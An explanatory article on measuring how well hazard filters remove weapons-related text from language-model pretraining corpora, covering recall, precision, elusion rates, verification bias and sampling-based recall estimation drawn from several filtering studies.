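# Recall, false positives and tolerable leakage in filtering hazardous text from AI training data

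## How a hazard filter works and how its errors are counted

A large language model learns most of what it knows in pretraining, the first and longest stage of its training, when it learns to predict the next word across an enormous body of text called the corpus. Much of that text comes from the public web. A corpus broad enough to cover chemistry and law will also contain some material on weapons, and the model learns from that too. Developers can respond afterward, for instance by training the finished model to refuse certain requests. They can also remove the material before pretraining with a hazard filter, which scores the documents in the corpus and removes the ones it classes as hazardous.

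The case for acting this early is strongest for open-weight models. Their developers publish the weights, the numbers that store what the model has learned, so anyone with a copy can train the model further. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work in which a few hundred steps or fewer of this fine-tuning undid the safeguards that developers had added at the end of training. An attacker cannot recover knowledge that the model never acquired, but can still try to train the model on it.

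Developers also filter for reasons that have little to do with weapons. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes removing duplicates, sexual content and sensitive personal data from the corpus under the heading of safety, and leaves filters for individual harms to later work. This safety filter, as described, is not a hazard filter in the sense used here.

### The path of one document

The filter that O'Brien and colleagues used starts with a keyword check. A program compares each document, such as a web page about an outbreak of a livestock virus, with a blocklist of 6,178 technical terms. If the document contains fewer than two of them, it stays in the corpus without further inspection. (The paper gives the trigger as "two or more" terms in some places and "more than two" in another.) String matching needs no specialised hardware, which matters when there are 409,935,485 documents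 to check. The keyword check cleared 91.58% of them, leaving roughly 34.5 million for closer inspection.

Suppose the livestock page contains five of the terms. It then goes to a classifier, a small language model trained on labelled examples to tell two kinds of text apart. O'Brien and colleagues trained one, ModernBERT-Large, on 198,184 documents, a mixture of hazardous-topic papers, general biology papers and ordinary web text. The classifier gives the page a score between 0 and 1, and a higher score means the page more closely resembles the hazardous examples. ModernBERT can take in only 8,192 tokens (words or pieces of words) at a time, so the researchers split longer documents into chunks and removed the whole document if any chunk scored too high. Even in the version of the pipeline that used the most computation, building and running the filter added only 0.83% to the computation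 used to train the model.

The filter removes any document that scores above a set threshold. O'Brien and colleagues preferred to remove too much rather than too little, so they set the threshold at 0.0105, low enough that even a faint resemblance to hazardous text led to removal. This removed about 5% of documents from the annealing data, a final and more scientific portion of the training text, compared with 2.02% at a threshold of 0.5. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) used a threshold of 0.939 for a different classifier. Comparing the two thresholds doesn't show which filter was more lenient, because each classifier distributes its scores differently.

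Some researchers set a quota instead of choosing a threshold score. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, ranked the documents in their corpus by score and removed the highest-scoring ones until they had removed 20% of all tokens. The threshold is then the score of the last document removed.

### Counting the errors

Wherever developers set the threshold, some hazardous documents will fall below it and some harmless ones above it. In a hypothetical corpus of 400 million documents, about as many as O'Brien and colleagues had, 0.1%, or 400,000, are hazardous. The 0.1% is an assumption, because nobody has read and labelled a whole corpus. The filter removes 98% of the hazardous documents, close to what O'Brien and colleagues measured for their blocklist on labelled test documents, and 1% of the harmless ones.

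| | Removed | Kept | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous | 392,000 | 8,000 | 400,000 |
| Harmless | 3,996,000 | 395,604,000 | 399,600,000 |
| Total | 4,388,000 | 395,612,000 | 400,000,000 |

Each error rate is one cell of this table divided by a total, and the rates differ only in which cell and which total they use.

| Rate | Definition | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | Share of all documents that are hazardous | 400,000 / 400,000,000 = 0.1% |
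| Recall | Share of hazardous documents that the filter removes | 392,000 / 400,000 = 98% |
| Leakage rate | Share of hazardous documents that survive (one minus recall) | 8,000 / 400,000 = 2% |
| False positive rate | Share of harmless documents that the filter removes | 3,996,000 / 399,600,000 = 1% |
| Precision | Share of removed documents that are hazardous | 392,000 / 4,388,000 = about 9% |
| Elusion rate | Share of kept documents that are hazardous | 8,000 / 395,612,000 = about 0.002% |

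The 8,000 hazardous documents still in the corpus are the surviving documents, always given here as a count.

The term elusion comes from software-assisted document review in lawsuits. *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) defines it as the proportion of unreviewed documents that are relevant. For a hazard filter, it is the proportion of kept documents that are hazardous. The elusion rate and the leakage rate describe the same 8,000 documents, but the elusion rate is about a thousand times smaller, and a developer could truthfully quote either. The elusion rate is also small whenever the hazard is rare. Even a filter that removed nothing would have an elusion rate equal to the prevalence, 0.1%, which still sounds reassuring. Comparing the elusion rate with the prevalence is more informative, and shows that this filter has reduced the hazardous share of the text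 roughly fiftyfold.

Accuracy, the share of all documents that the filter sorts correctly, is misleading here because a filter that removes nothing is more accurate (99.9%) than the filter in the example (99.0%).

A filter can have high precision and low recall. Grossman and Cormack (2020), in *Vetting and Validation of AI-Enabled Tools for Electronic Discovery*, warn that people who search large collections often take high precision as a sign of high recall. Suppose a very cautious filter removes just 1,000 documents from the example corpus, all of them hazardous. Its precision is 100%, and anyone who checked a sample of the removed documents would find no errors, but 399,000 hazardous documents would still be in the corpus.

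Researchers often combine precision and recall into a single number, the F1 score, which is their harmonic mean (twice their product divided by their sum). It ranges from 0 to 1 and is high only when both are high. The filter in the example has an F1 score of 0.16, which most readers would take to mean that the classifier is broken. The score is low because the filter's precision is low, even though its recall is fine.

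Grossman and Cormack also point out that when a document has to pass through several stages in turn, the recalls multiply, so three stages of 70% each give an overall recall of only 34%. The same applies to a filter that runs a keyword blocklist before a classifier, because it removes a hazardous document only if the blocklist catches it and the classifier then scores it above the threshold. If the blocklist catches 99% of hazardous documents and the classifier catches 99% of those, the recall of the whole filter is 98%, the figure in the example. Even a perfect classifier could not raise the filter's recall above 99%, because it never receives the documents that the blocklist missed.

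False positive rates multiply in the same way, which makes using two stages attractive. If the blocklist flags 10% of harmless documents and the classifier upholds a tenth of those flags, the overall false positive rate is 1%. A developer can also run two detectors side by side and remove whatever either one flags. Recall then rises or stays the same, and so does the number of harmless documents lost. Chen and colleagues tried this with a list of hazardous names and terms alongside their classifier.

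### Why rare hazards mean low precision

A precision of 9% means that about ten of every eleven removed documents were harmless. The filter in the example distinguishes the two kinds of document rather well, removing hazardous ones at 98 times the rate of harmless ones, but precision is low because hazardous documents are rare. For every 100 of them, the corpus holds 99,900 harmless documents. The filter removes 98 of the 100 hazardous documents and 1% of the harmless ones, which is 999, so hazardous documents make up 98 of the 1,097 removed, or 9%.

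Written as odds, the relation is:

hazardous : harmless among removed documents = (recall / false positive rate) × (hazardous : harmless in the corpus)

In the example, the odds are 98 × (1 / 999), or about 1 to 10. The first factor depends on the filter and the second on the corpus, so improving the classifier can change only the first. The table below holds the filter's recall at 98% and its false positive rate at 1%, and changes only the prevalence.

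| Prevalence | Hazardous documents | Surviving documents | Harmless documents removed | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 200 million | 4 million | 2.0 million | 99% |
| 10% | 40 million | 800,000 | 3.6 million | 92% |
| 1% | 4 million | 80,000 | 4.0 million | 50% |
| 0.1% | 400,000 | 8,000 | 4.0 million | 9% |
| 0.01% | 40,000 | 800 | 4.0 million | 1% |

Once the hazard is rare, making it rarer barely changes the number of harmless documents removed. Precision falls sharply because there are far fewer hazardous documents to remove. Researchers tend to test classifiers on collections with plenty of hazardous documents, as in the top row. On a half-and-half collection, this same filter would have an F1 score of 0.98.

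Better precision at a prevalence of 0.1% requires a much lower false positive rate. To reach 50% precision without losing recall, the filter could remove only about one in a thousand harmless documents. To reach 90%, it could remove only about one in nine thousand.

Whether 9% is acceptable is a separate question. The four million documents are only 1% of the harmless text, but they are the ones that most resemble hazardous documents, so the loss falls heavily on a few subjects. A developer would hardly notice losing the same number at random.

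### Three studies that trained models on filtered text

The document-level metrics discussed so far measure how well a filter sorts documents. A model-level metric measures what a model trained on the filtered corpus knows or can do. Measuring this is expensive because it requires pretraining at least two models, one with the filter and one without, and comparing them. EleutherAI, the research group that led the paper *Deep Ignorance*, noted in a 2025 companion article that some developers reported filtering for safety, but none had described their methods, how much text they removed or the effect on the model. Three studies have since supplied much of the public evidence on model-level effects.

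O'Brien and colleagues, from EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). They trained each model on 550 billion tokens, of which 500 billion were web text and 50 billion were the annealing data. Their filter targeted proxy knowledge, which is closely related to the real hazard but less dangerous. Researchers remove the proxy and test for it in place of the hazard. EleutherAI explains that because the proxy is not unsafe in itself, the group could be fairly open about its data and results. The group tested the models on WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice biology exam written by subject experts.

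The creators of WMDP-Bio had also assembled 24,453 scientific papers containing the proxy knowledge and 66,360 on general biology. To build the blocklist, O'Brien and colleagues had a large language model extract technical terms from 15,231 of the proxy papers, then kept the terms that were sufficiently typical of proxy papers compared with general biology papers. They then compared two filters. The strong filter removes every document the blocklist catches. The weak filter does the same in the 500 billion tokens of web text, but lets the classifier overrule the blocklist in the annealing data. The strong filter removed 8.42% of the pretraining documents, nearly eight times the share removed by the filter in the running example. The researchers replaced the missing text by repeating part of the remaining data, so that every model trained on the same number of tokens. Because the architecture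 and training settings were also identical, they can attribute differences in test scores to the filtering.

Chen and colleagues at Anthropic filtered text on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They trained pairs of models from scratch, one on an unfiltered dataset and one on a filtered dataset. To keep the datasets the same size without repeating text, they drew the filtered one from a larger pool, so the filtered model was trained on some harmless documents that the unfiltered model was not. They tried six ways of scoring documents, from simple matching of hazardous names to prompting Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet to judge them. Running a model of that size over the entire corpus would have been too expensive, so they used a much smaller fine-tuned classifier. They lacked labelled documents, so they compared the classifiers on hazardous and harmless examples written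 by language models. They tested the trained models on WMDP questions and, for harmless abilities, on natural science, general knowledge, mathematics, prose and code.

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) filtered out medical text as a stand-in for hazardous text. They lacked the resources to train models large enough to show dangerous capabilities, but small models do acquire medical knowledge, and existing exams can measure it. They trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages. The models were supposed to lose medical knowledge but keep biology, a neighbouring subject. Except in experiments that varied the filter's threshold, Rathi and Radford chose the threshold that gave the highest F1 score on held-out documents. The F1 score weights precision and recall equally. Glarou and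 Jaggi later used the same stand-in and corpus.

Rathi and Radford also changed the unit of removal from documents to tokens. One of their sample documents praises a water-saving way of growing vegetables and mentions in passing that it lowers the risk of food poisoning. A document filter has to keep or discard the whole article, while a token filter can take out only the few words about disease. They did this in two ways. With loss masking, the medical words stay in the model's context, but the model is not trained to predict them. With removal, a neutral placeholder replaces the words. The two-by-two table also works for tokens, with token counts in the cells, but 98% recall of tokens is not directly comparable to 98% recall of documents.

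Medicine is an imperfect stand-in for weapons when measuring precision. Educational web pages discuss medicine often and weapons rarely, so a medical filter probably works somewhere near the upper rows of the prevalence table, where good precision is easy to achieve. Rathi and Radford's findings about how models respond to missing text may well transfer to weapons, but their precision figures almost certainly do not.

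In the running example, the numbers in the top row of the two-by-two table were assumptions. A developer with a real corpus has to find out how many hazardous documents get through the filter without being able to read every document. The example also leaves open what a model loses when the filter removes about four million harmless documents, and whether the 8,000 hazardous documents that remain among nearly 400 million are enough to teach a model what the filter was meant to keep from it.

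## What a labelled test set can and cannot show

The easiest way to estimate a filter's errors is to run it on already labelled documents. O'Brien and colleagues tested the blocklist, the keyword stage of their filter, on 30,330 labelled documents they had held back. In the table, proxy documents are those containing proxy knowledge.

| Source | Proxy documents | Other documents |
|---|---|---|
| Documents with expert labels, mostly scientific papers | 2,444 | 7,483 |
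| Rewrites of papers by a language model | 7,338 | 5,401 |
| Web pages labelled by a language model | 1,027 | 6,637 |
| Total | 10,809 | 19,521 |

The WMDP-Bio creators supplied the expert labels. A small language model rewrote many of the papers as lectures, exams and articles. A larger model, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, classified web pages by whether they contained proxy knowledge.

The blocklist had a recall of 98.02% and a precision of 58.28% on the papers and rewrites alone. With the web pages added, recall was 98.21% and precision was 44.02%. O'Brien and colleagues conclude, in both the original paper and the peer-reviewed 2026 version, that the blocklist probably catches the vast majority of proxy documents. They may be right, but the test is weaker evidence for this than a recall of 98% suggests, and neither precision figure applies to the corpus.

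### Why precision and false positives change on the corpus

Proxy documents make up 36% of the full test set and a far smaller share of the web, so precision would change on the corpus even if the blocklist treated each kind of document as it did in the test. The same problem arises in medicine when researchers recruit people with a disease separately from people without it. UCSF's *Critical appraisal of studies of diagnostic test accuracy*, a course chapter, points out that such a study can't provide the probability that a person with a positive result is ill, which is the medical counterpart of precision. The proportion of positive results in the study that come from ill people depends on how many people of each kind the researchers chose to recruit.

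The false positive rate doesn't depend on prevalence, so it might seem safer to apply to other data. The published scores are enough to calculate it. A recall of 98.21% means that the blocklist flagged about 10,616 of the 10,809 proxy documents. Those made up 44.02% of everything it flagged (its precision), so it also flagged about 13,500 of the 19,521 other documents in the test, a false positive rate of 69%.

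The blocklist flagged 69% of the harmless documents in the labelled test set, but 8.42% of all documents in the pretraining corpus (34.5 million). The test set therefore overstates the blocklist's false positive rate on the corpus at least eightfold.

The gap arises because the harmless test documents closely resemble hazardous ones. Most of the papers are about general biology and share much of their vocabulary with the proxy papers. The blocklist flagged about 53% of the harmless papers and rewrites. The web pages raise the figure further because O'Brien and colleagues took them only from pages that the blocklist had already flagged, so every harmless one is a false positive. That part of the test therefore excludes typical web pages, such as those about football or mortgages. UCSF warns of the opposite problem in medical studies, which often recruit people whose disease, or lack of it,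 is more clear-cut than in ordinary practice.

The test set's high prevalence inflates precision, while its near misses lower it. The web labels offer a more direct estimate. O'Brien and colleagues used Llama to label 74,865 flagged web pages across their training, validation and test sets, and it classified 8,538 of them (11%) as proxy documents. If those pages are typical of what the blocklist flags and the labels are right, the blocklist's precision on the web is about 11%, far below either published score.

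By the same calculation, the 34.5 million flagged documents include about 3.9 million proxy documents, or roughly 1% of the corpus. O'Brien and colleagues also ran a version of the filter in which the classifier reviewed the flagged documents at a threshold of 0.5. This version removed 0.94% of the pretraining documents. The agreement is encouraging, but the two estimates are not independent because the classifier was trained partly on Llama's labels.

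### Checking only what the filter flagged

The choice of web pages also affects recall. A page with too few blocklist terms could not enter the test, so the blocklist could not miss any of the 1,027 proxy pages. The published recall of 98.02% on 9,782 papers and rewrites means 194 misses. Adding 1,027 pages with no misses gives 194 misses out of 10,809 documents. That is a recall of 98.21%, which matches the published score, so the small increase comes entirely from how the researchers selected the pages.

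Medical researchers call this problem verification bias. It arises when they are more likely to check the true condition of people who test positive than of people who test negative, usually because the confirming test is expensive or invasive. *Verification Bias* (Alonzo, 2014) gives a hypothetical example of 1,000 people, 100 of whom have a disease. The screening test detects 80 of the 100, so its recall (sensitivity in medicine) is 80%. It also wrongly flags 90 of the 900 healthy people. The researchers then check everyone who tested positive but only a tenth of those who tested negative.

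| | Tested positive | Tested negative |
|---|---|---|
| Checked, has the disease | 80 | 2 |
| Checked, healthy | 90 | 81 |
| Not checked | 0 | 747 |
| Total | 170 | 830 |

Among the people they checked, the test found 80 of the 82 with the disease, an apparent recall of 98%. The other 18 people with the disease are among the 747 whom nobody checked. The precision figure, 80 of 170, is still correct because precision concerns only people who tested positive. For the same reason, a sample of flagged web pages can give a fair estimate of the blocklist's precision but cannot be used to estimate its recall.

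The mistake is common. A review cited in *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* found verification bias in 54% of 112 studies in major medical journals.

Begg and Greenes published a correction in 1983. It takes the rate of disease among the checked people in each group and applies it to the whole group. In Alonzo's example, 2 of the 83 people checked after a negative result had the disease. Applied to all 830, that rate gives 20 missed cases, and recall returns to 80 out of 100. For a hazard filter, the calculation is:

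recall = (removed documents × precision) / (removed documents × precision + kept documents × elusion rate)

The correction can be large. Alonzo applies it to a study of 487 emergency patients with chest pain, in which doctors used an ultrasound stress test to look for coronary artery disease. They checked the results by angiography, an invasive procedure, in 62.5% of the patients who tested positive and 6.9% of those who tested negative. The test's estimated sensitivity was 74% based only on the patients who had angiography, and 24% after correction.

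The formula can't give the blocklist's recall because the labelled web pages include none that the blocklist had cleared, so the elusion rate is unknown. The table below uses the rough estimate of 3.9 million flagged proxy documents to show how much recall depends on that rate.

| Assumed elusion rate | Surviving proxy documents | Recall of the blocklist |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 38,000 | 99% |
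| 1 in 1,000 | 375,000 | 91% |
| 1 in 100 | 3.75 million | 51% |

For the blocklist to reach 98% recall on the corpus, no more than about one in 4,700 of the documents it cleared could contain proxy knowledge. The rate may well be that low, since most web pages have nothing to do with virology, but the labelled test set provides no evidence about it. The only way to get that evidence is to check some of the cleared documents, ideally a random sample.

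A small check is not enough, because the corrected figure becomes unstable when researchers find only a few missed cases. Cronin and Vickers (2008) show this in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*. They re-examine a study of 435 women that reported a corrected sensitivity of 100% for a cervical cancer test. The researchers in that study had found no missed cases, and finding just one would have lowered the figure to 70%.

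The instability is worse in a web corpus because each miss in the sample stands for so many documents. Suppose a developer checks 1,000 of the 375 million documents that the blocklist cleared. If none contains proxy knowledge, the corrected recall is 100%. If one does, it is 91%, and if two do, it is 84%.

The correction also assumes that the choice of which cases to check depends only on the test result. De Groot, Bossuyt and colleagues (2011) note in *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* that doctors often consider a patient's history as well. A developer would violate the assumption by checking only the kept documents that looked suspicious. Those probably contain more hazardous text than the rest, so the developer would overestimate the elusion rate and underestimate recall.

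### Scientific papers and the rest of the web

Even a test without verification bias would measure recall only on the kinds of document it contained. These may differ from the documents in the corpus, a mismatch researchers call distribution shift. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that their expert-labelled documents are almost all scientific papers, while the corpus is much more varied and could hold the same knowledge in news articles or lecture transcripts.

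The blocklist seems especially exposed to it, because an explanation in everyday language may contain none of the technical terms on the list. Length matters too, since a full paper has thousands of words in which to use two of the terms and a short forum post has far fewer.

Sampling error is negligible by comparison. The 7,338 rewritten proxy documents are roughly three versions of each of 2,444 papers, so they provide less information than 7,338 independent documents would. But even 2,444 independent papers would give a margin of error of only about half a percentage point around the blocklist's 98% result. That margin applies only to more papers of the same kind.

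O'Brien and colleagues think it plausible that most proxy knowledge is in scientific documents. If so, the test set resembles the hazardous part of the corpus better than it first appears. When they looked at web documents that the filter had removed, they found that papers were a common source of likely proxy knowledge. This is weak support, because the filter removes a document only if it contains the blocklist's scientific terms, so they would not have seen proxy knowledge written in plainer language.

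The researchers took three steps to make their labelled data more varied, but these help the classifier more than they help test the blocklist. One step added documents on cybersecurity, economics, physics, chemistry and law, all labelled harmless. This makes the harmless examples more varied but adds no new kinds of hazardous document.

Another step was to have a model rewrite every proxy paper, and some of the general biology papers, as a lecture, an exam and an article. They kept all versions of a paper in the same part of the data so that the classifier could not train on one version and be tested on another. The rewrites change the format and tone, which helps because the classifier might otherwise learn to recognise academic style. But they told the model to keep all technical terminology in the lectures, and the blocklist matches those terms, so the lectures are hardly a new test of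 the blocklist.

The last step was to add the web pages that Llama had labelled. The blocklist had flagged all of these pages, so they cannot measure its recall. They are still the right material for training and testing the classifier, because it receives only flagged documents in normal use.

The web labels also differ in quality from the expert ones. Llama labelled the pages and had also helped write the blocklist, so the labels and the list may share some blind spots. O'Brien and colleagues refined Llama's labelling instructions using their validation documents, many of which were papers or rewrites of papers.

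De Groot and colleagues describe how mixing two standards of proof can distort a test's measured accuracy. In a study of a physical test for ruling out elbow fractures, patients with a positive result were supposed to have an X-ray, and most others a follow-up phone call. The original study treated the two as equivalent. When judged by X-ray alone, a negative result was less reliable than the study had reported and fell short of the 97% reliability that doctors wanted. They recommend reporting accuracy separately for each standard. For the blocklist, the web pages on their own would give a precision of 13% and a recall of 100%, and any reader could have seen from that recall that something was wrong with the test.

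### Comparing filters and catching failures

A bad result on a labelled test set is more informative than a good one. If the blocklist had missed a third of the proxy papers, even though it was built from very similar ones, there would be little reason to expect it to do better on unfamiliar text. The test could also expose a programming error or a badly chosen threshold before anyone spent money on pretraining.

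Labelled documents are also useful for choosing between versions of a filter. O'Brien and colleagues used their validation documents to decide how typical of proxy papers a term had to be to stay on the blocklist. Such comparisons are fairly safe when distribution shift affects the versions similarly. Comparing a keyword list with a classifier is riskier, because the one that does better on papers could do worse on forum posts. Similar caution applies to Chen and colleagues' comparison of classifiers on documents written by language models.

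Developers can also compare the recall of two filters on the corpus itself, even if they check only the documents that the filters flag. Pepe develops such a method for cancer screening, where doctors often follow up only the patients who test positive. It works because both recalls have the same unknown denominator, the number of hazardous documents in the corpus, which cancels out when one recall is divided by the other. If one filter finds 900 hazardous documents and the other finds 600, the first has 1.5 times the recall of the second. But their actual recalls remain unknown. They would be 90% and 60% if the corpus held 1,000 hazardous documents, and 0.9% and 0.6% if it held 100,000.

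## Estimating recall by sampling the corpus

A developer can estimate how many hazardous documents a filter missed by labelling a random sample of the documents it kept (395.6 million in the running example) and scaling up the result. But missed documents are so rare that a sample of ordinary size can contain none, and finding none is much weaker evidence of high recall than it looks.

### The basic estimator

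Webber (2012), in *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals*, sets out the method for document searches, where the documents that a search retrieves correspond to the ones that a hazard filter removes. For a filter, it has three steps:

1. Label a random sample of removed documents and multiply the hazardous share by the number removed. This estimates how many hazardous documents the filter caught.
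2. Label a random sample of kept documents and multiply the hazardous share by the number kept. This estimates the surviving documents.
3. Divide the number caught by the number caught plus the number surviving.

This is the same formula as the correction for verification bias, but now both rates come from random samples.

Suppose the developer labels 1,000 of the 4,388,000 removed documents and finds 89 hazardous ones. This gives an estimate of about 390,500 hazardous documents caught, close to the true 392,000, with a 95% range of about 313,000 to 468,000. The uncertainty has little effect on estimated recall. With 8,000 hazardous documents surviving the filter, recall would be 97.5% at the low end of the range and 98.3% at the high end.

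The number of hazardous documents among those kept is much harder to estimate. A sample of 3,000 contains 0.06 hazardous documents on average, and no possible result gives an estimate close to the true recall of 98%. About 94% of the time, the developer finds none and estimates a recall of 100%. Nearly all the rest of the time, they find one, which scales up to about 132,000 surviving hazardous documents and lowers the estimate to 75%.

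Webber points out that this gives people who evaluate their own systems a perverse incentive to use small samples, since a smaller sample is less likely to include a relevant document that the search missed. Small samples also tend to give recall estimates that are too high on average. In one of his examples, a search retrieves 1,000 of 4,000 relevant documents, so its recall is 25%. With samples of 100 retrieved and 100 unretrieved documents, the average estimate is 31%.

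A confidence interval at least shows the uncertainty, if the method suits rare events. The usual method, which takes the estimate plus or minus about two standard errors, does not. In Webber's simulations of large legal searches, its 95% intervals contained the true recall only 86% of the time. For one team in a 2009 evaluation of legal search, it gives an impossible upper limit of 107%.

Webber recommends a Bayesian method instead. It starts from a weak assumption about how many hazardous documents each group contains, updates it with the sample, and draws many pairs of plausible counts, one for each group. Each pair gives a value for recall, and the middle 95% of those values form the interval. In the running example, the sample contains 89 hazardous documents among 1,000 removed ones and none among 3,000 kept ones, so the interval runs from about 54% to almost 100%.

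He also advises using roughly a fifth of the labels on retrieved documents and the rest on unretrieved ones, at least when only recall is being estimated. If hazardous documents are very rare among those the filter keeps, the share of labels for kept documents should probably be even higher.

### How much a clean sample proves

When a sample contains no hazardous documents at all, the upper limit has a simple exact form. If a share *p* of the kept documents is hazardous, the chance that *n* random draws are all harmless is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%:

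upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, derive this limit for small drug trials in which no patient has had a particular side effect. The commonly used rule of three approximates the limit as 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very nearly −3. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend the rule to surgeons who report no complications in a series of more than 30 operations.

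Finding no misses in a sample of 3,000 kept documents therefore puts an upper limit of 0.1% on the elusion rate. But 0.1% of the kept documents is about 395,600, slightly more than the 392,000 hazardous documents that the filter caught, so the developer can conclude only that recall is at least about 50%.

| Kept documents labelled, none hazardous | Surviving documents, at most | Recall, at least |
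|---|---|---|
| 300 | 3.96 million | 9% |
| 3,000 | 395,600 | 50% |
| 30,000 | 39,600 | 91% |
| 148,000 | 8,000 | 98% |
| 300,000 | 4,000 | 99% |

These limits treat the number caught as known. If the true number were 313,000, the bottom of the range estimated from the removed sample, showing 98% recall would take about 186,000 clean draws instead of 148,000.

At a minute per document, 148,000 labels would take one person more than a year of full-time work. Some kinds of labelling go faster. In *DEMUN*, Dvořák, Bím and colleagues (2026) describe a search for musical notation in a library's scanned pages, in which four people checked 100,000 pages in less than two weeks. But musical notation is recognisable at a glance, while deciding whether a virology paper is hazardous can take an expert much longer.

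A filter that only just meets the target will probably fail the test, even if the developer can afford the labels. If its true recall is exactly 98%, a sample of 148,000 documents contains three hazardous ones on average, and the chance of finding none is 5%. A filter with 99.5% recall would pass slightly less than half the time. A filter would need a recall of about 99.85% to pass four times out of five.

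A larger sample makes the test fairer because the developer can accept a few hits. About 520,000 draws with no more than five hits also show a recall of at least 98%. A filter with a true recall of 99% would pass this test 57% of the time, compared with 22% for the test that requires 148,000 clean draws. The developer has to fix the sample size and the permitted number of hits beforehand, because anyone who can keep sampling until the results look good will eventually pass.

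The upper limit is also easy to misuse. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, argue that putting a cautious 95% limit into later calculations can backfire, and that it is better to be "candid than conservative". They recommend combining the sample with everything else known about the rate and carrying the whole range of plausible values forward. A developer who mistook the upper limit of 395,600 for a forecast of how many documents survived the filter might spend heavily on a second filter that wasn't needed. However, the other evidence about the rate would come largely from labelled test sets, and the sample was supposed to check whether those results apply to the kept documents.

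### Sampling where survivors are likely

Marchant and Rubinstein (2020), in *Needle in a Haystack*, explain why random sampling is so inefficient here. When a developer estimates recall from a simple random sample of the whole corpus, the variance of the estimate is approximately:

variance = recall × (1 − recall) / (number of labels × prevalence)

The number of labels needed is therefore inversely proportional to prevalence. At a recall of 98% and a prevalence of 0.1%, estimating recall with a margin of error of one percentage point takes about 750,000 labels. A few thousand labels would be enough to estimate the filter's accuracy, but accuracy is misleading when hazards are rare.

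Simple random sampling mostly draws documents that nobody suspects are hazardous. The developer can sample more efficiently by using the classifier's scores, because hazardous documents that survived filtering probably score higher than typical kept documents. In stratified sampling, the developer divides the kept documents into groups (strata) by score, samples each group separately, estimates the number of hazardous documents in each and adds up the estimates.

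Suppose that 4 million kept documents scored just below the threshold and contain 7,000 of the 8,000 hazardous documents that the filter missed, while the other 391.6 million contain the remaining 1,000. The developer labels 10,000 documents from each stratum. The high-scoring sample contains about 17 or 18 hazardous documents, each representing 400 in the stratum, so the estimate for that stratum will usually be within about 3,300 of the true number. If the developer had instead spread 20,000 labels randomly over all the kept documents, they would most likely have found no hazardous documents.

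*An AI-powered Tool for Central Bank Business Liaisons* (2025) reports that stratified sampling gave more precise recall estimates than random sampling on real text. The classifier looks for paragraphs about wages in a central bank's records of talks with firms. Most paragraphs are about other topics, and most of the wage paragraphs score above 0.9. The researchers divided the paragraphs into ten strata and sampled 60 from each. Over 1,000 repetitions, the spread of the recall estimate was 0.014 with stratified sampling and 0.034 with random sampling, and both methods gave the right answer on average.

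Stratification improves the estimate of recall but does not necessarily raise the lower bound on it. In the example, the low-scoring sample will almost certainly contain no hazardous documents. By the rule of three, 10,000 clean draws from 391.6 million documents still allow about 117,500 hazardous documents, so the developer can only rule out recall below about 76%. A clean random sample of 20,000 would have ruled out recall below 87%. Labels near the threshold provide good information about documents that the filter almost caught, but none about hazardous documents that the classifier scored as harmless, such as an explanation in everyday language.

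A filter like that of O'Brien and colleagues poses a further problem, because the classifier never scored the 375 million documents that the blocklist cleared. To stratify them, a developer would have to run the classifier on them, or at least on a few million chosen at random. Stratifying by the number of blocklist terms in each document, zero or one, would take less computation but would be cruder.

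Importance sampling extends the idea from groups to single documents. The developer gives every document its own probability of selection and weights each labelled document by the inverse of that probability. A hazardous document selected with a probability of 1 in 400 counts as 400 documents, and one selected with a probability of 1 in 40,000 counts as 40,000. The weights correct for the uneven selection, so the estimated number of surviving hazardous documents is right on average even if the probabilities were badly chosen. Bad choices do make the estimate erratic, because one unexpected hazardous document with a weight of 40,000 can outweigh all the others.

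Sawade, Landwehr and Scheffer (2010), in *Active Estimation of F-Measures*, worked out which probabilities give the least variable estimate of the F score. Recall is a special case of the F score, and for recall the formula becomes quite simple:

kept document: probability ∝ recall × √(chance that the document is hazardous)

removed document: probability ∝ (1 − recall) × √(chance that the document is hazardous)

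A document's chance of selection should scale with the square root of its probability of being hazardous, so a document that is 100 times as likely to be hazardous should have only 10 times the chance of selection. When recall is 98%, a document the filter kept should be 49 times as likely to be selected as a removed document with the same probability of being hazardous.

The formula requires the developer to know each document's chance of being hazardous and the very recall they are trying to estimate. *In Search of an Entity Resolution OASIS* (Marchant and Rubinstein, 2017) introduces an algorithm, OASIS, that estimates both as items are labelled. It groups items by score and uses the scores as rough first guesses of these chances. After each label, it revises its guesses, recalculates the selection probabilities and chooses the next item. Marchant and Rubinstein tested it on finding entries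 in two databases that describe the same thing, such as a product sold by two shops. At an imbalance of about 3,000 to 1, it needed up to 83% fewer labels than existing methods to estimate the F1 score equally well.

In the same tests, stratified sampling did little better than random sampling, probably because each stratum received labels in proportion to its size, so nearly all of them went to low-scoring items. The gains in the wage study and in the example above come from giving small, high-scoring strata far more than their proportional share of labels.

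Marchant and Rubinstein also found that the optimal formula can give some items no chance of selection, in which case the estimate may never converge on the true value. They therefore mix in some random sampling, one draw in a thousand in their experiments. This is enough to prove that the estimate converges as the number of labels grows without limit. With a budget of 10,000 labels, however, only about ten documents would come from a random sample of the whole corpus, which is too few to support conclusions about 375 million documents.

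*Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (Marsigli and Lopez de Haro, 2026) combines the two approaches by dividing the items into strata and using importance sampling within each. The paper estimates a classifier's error rate rather than its recall, but errors can also be rare. On a set of handwritten digits with an error rate of about 1%, the combined method with 100 labels had about one-ninth the mean squared error of random sampling. On a breast cancer dataset, where the scores predicted errors poorly, importance sampling alone did slightly worse than random sampling, and the combination did better than either. On another digits dataset, importance sampling alone was clearly better than the combination.

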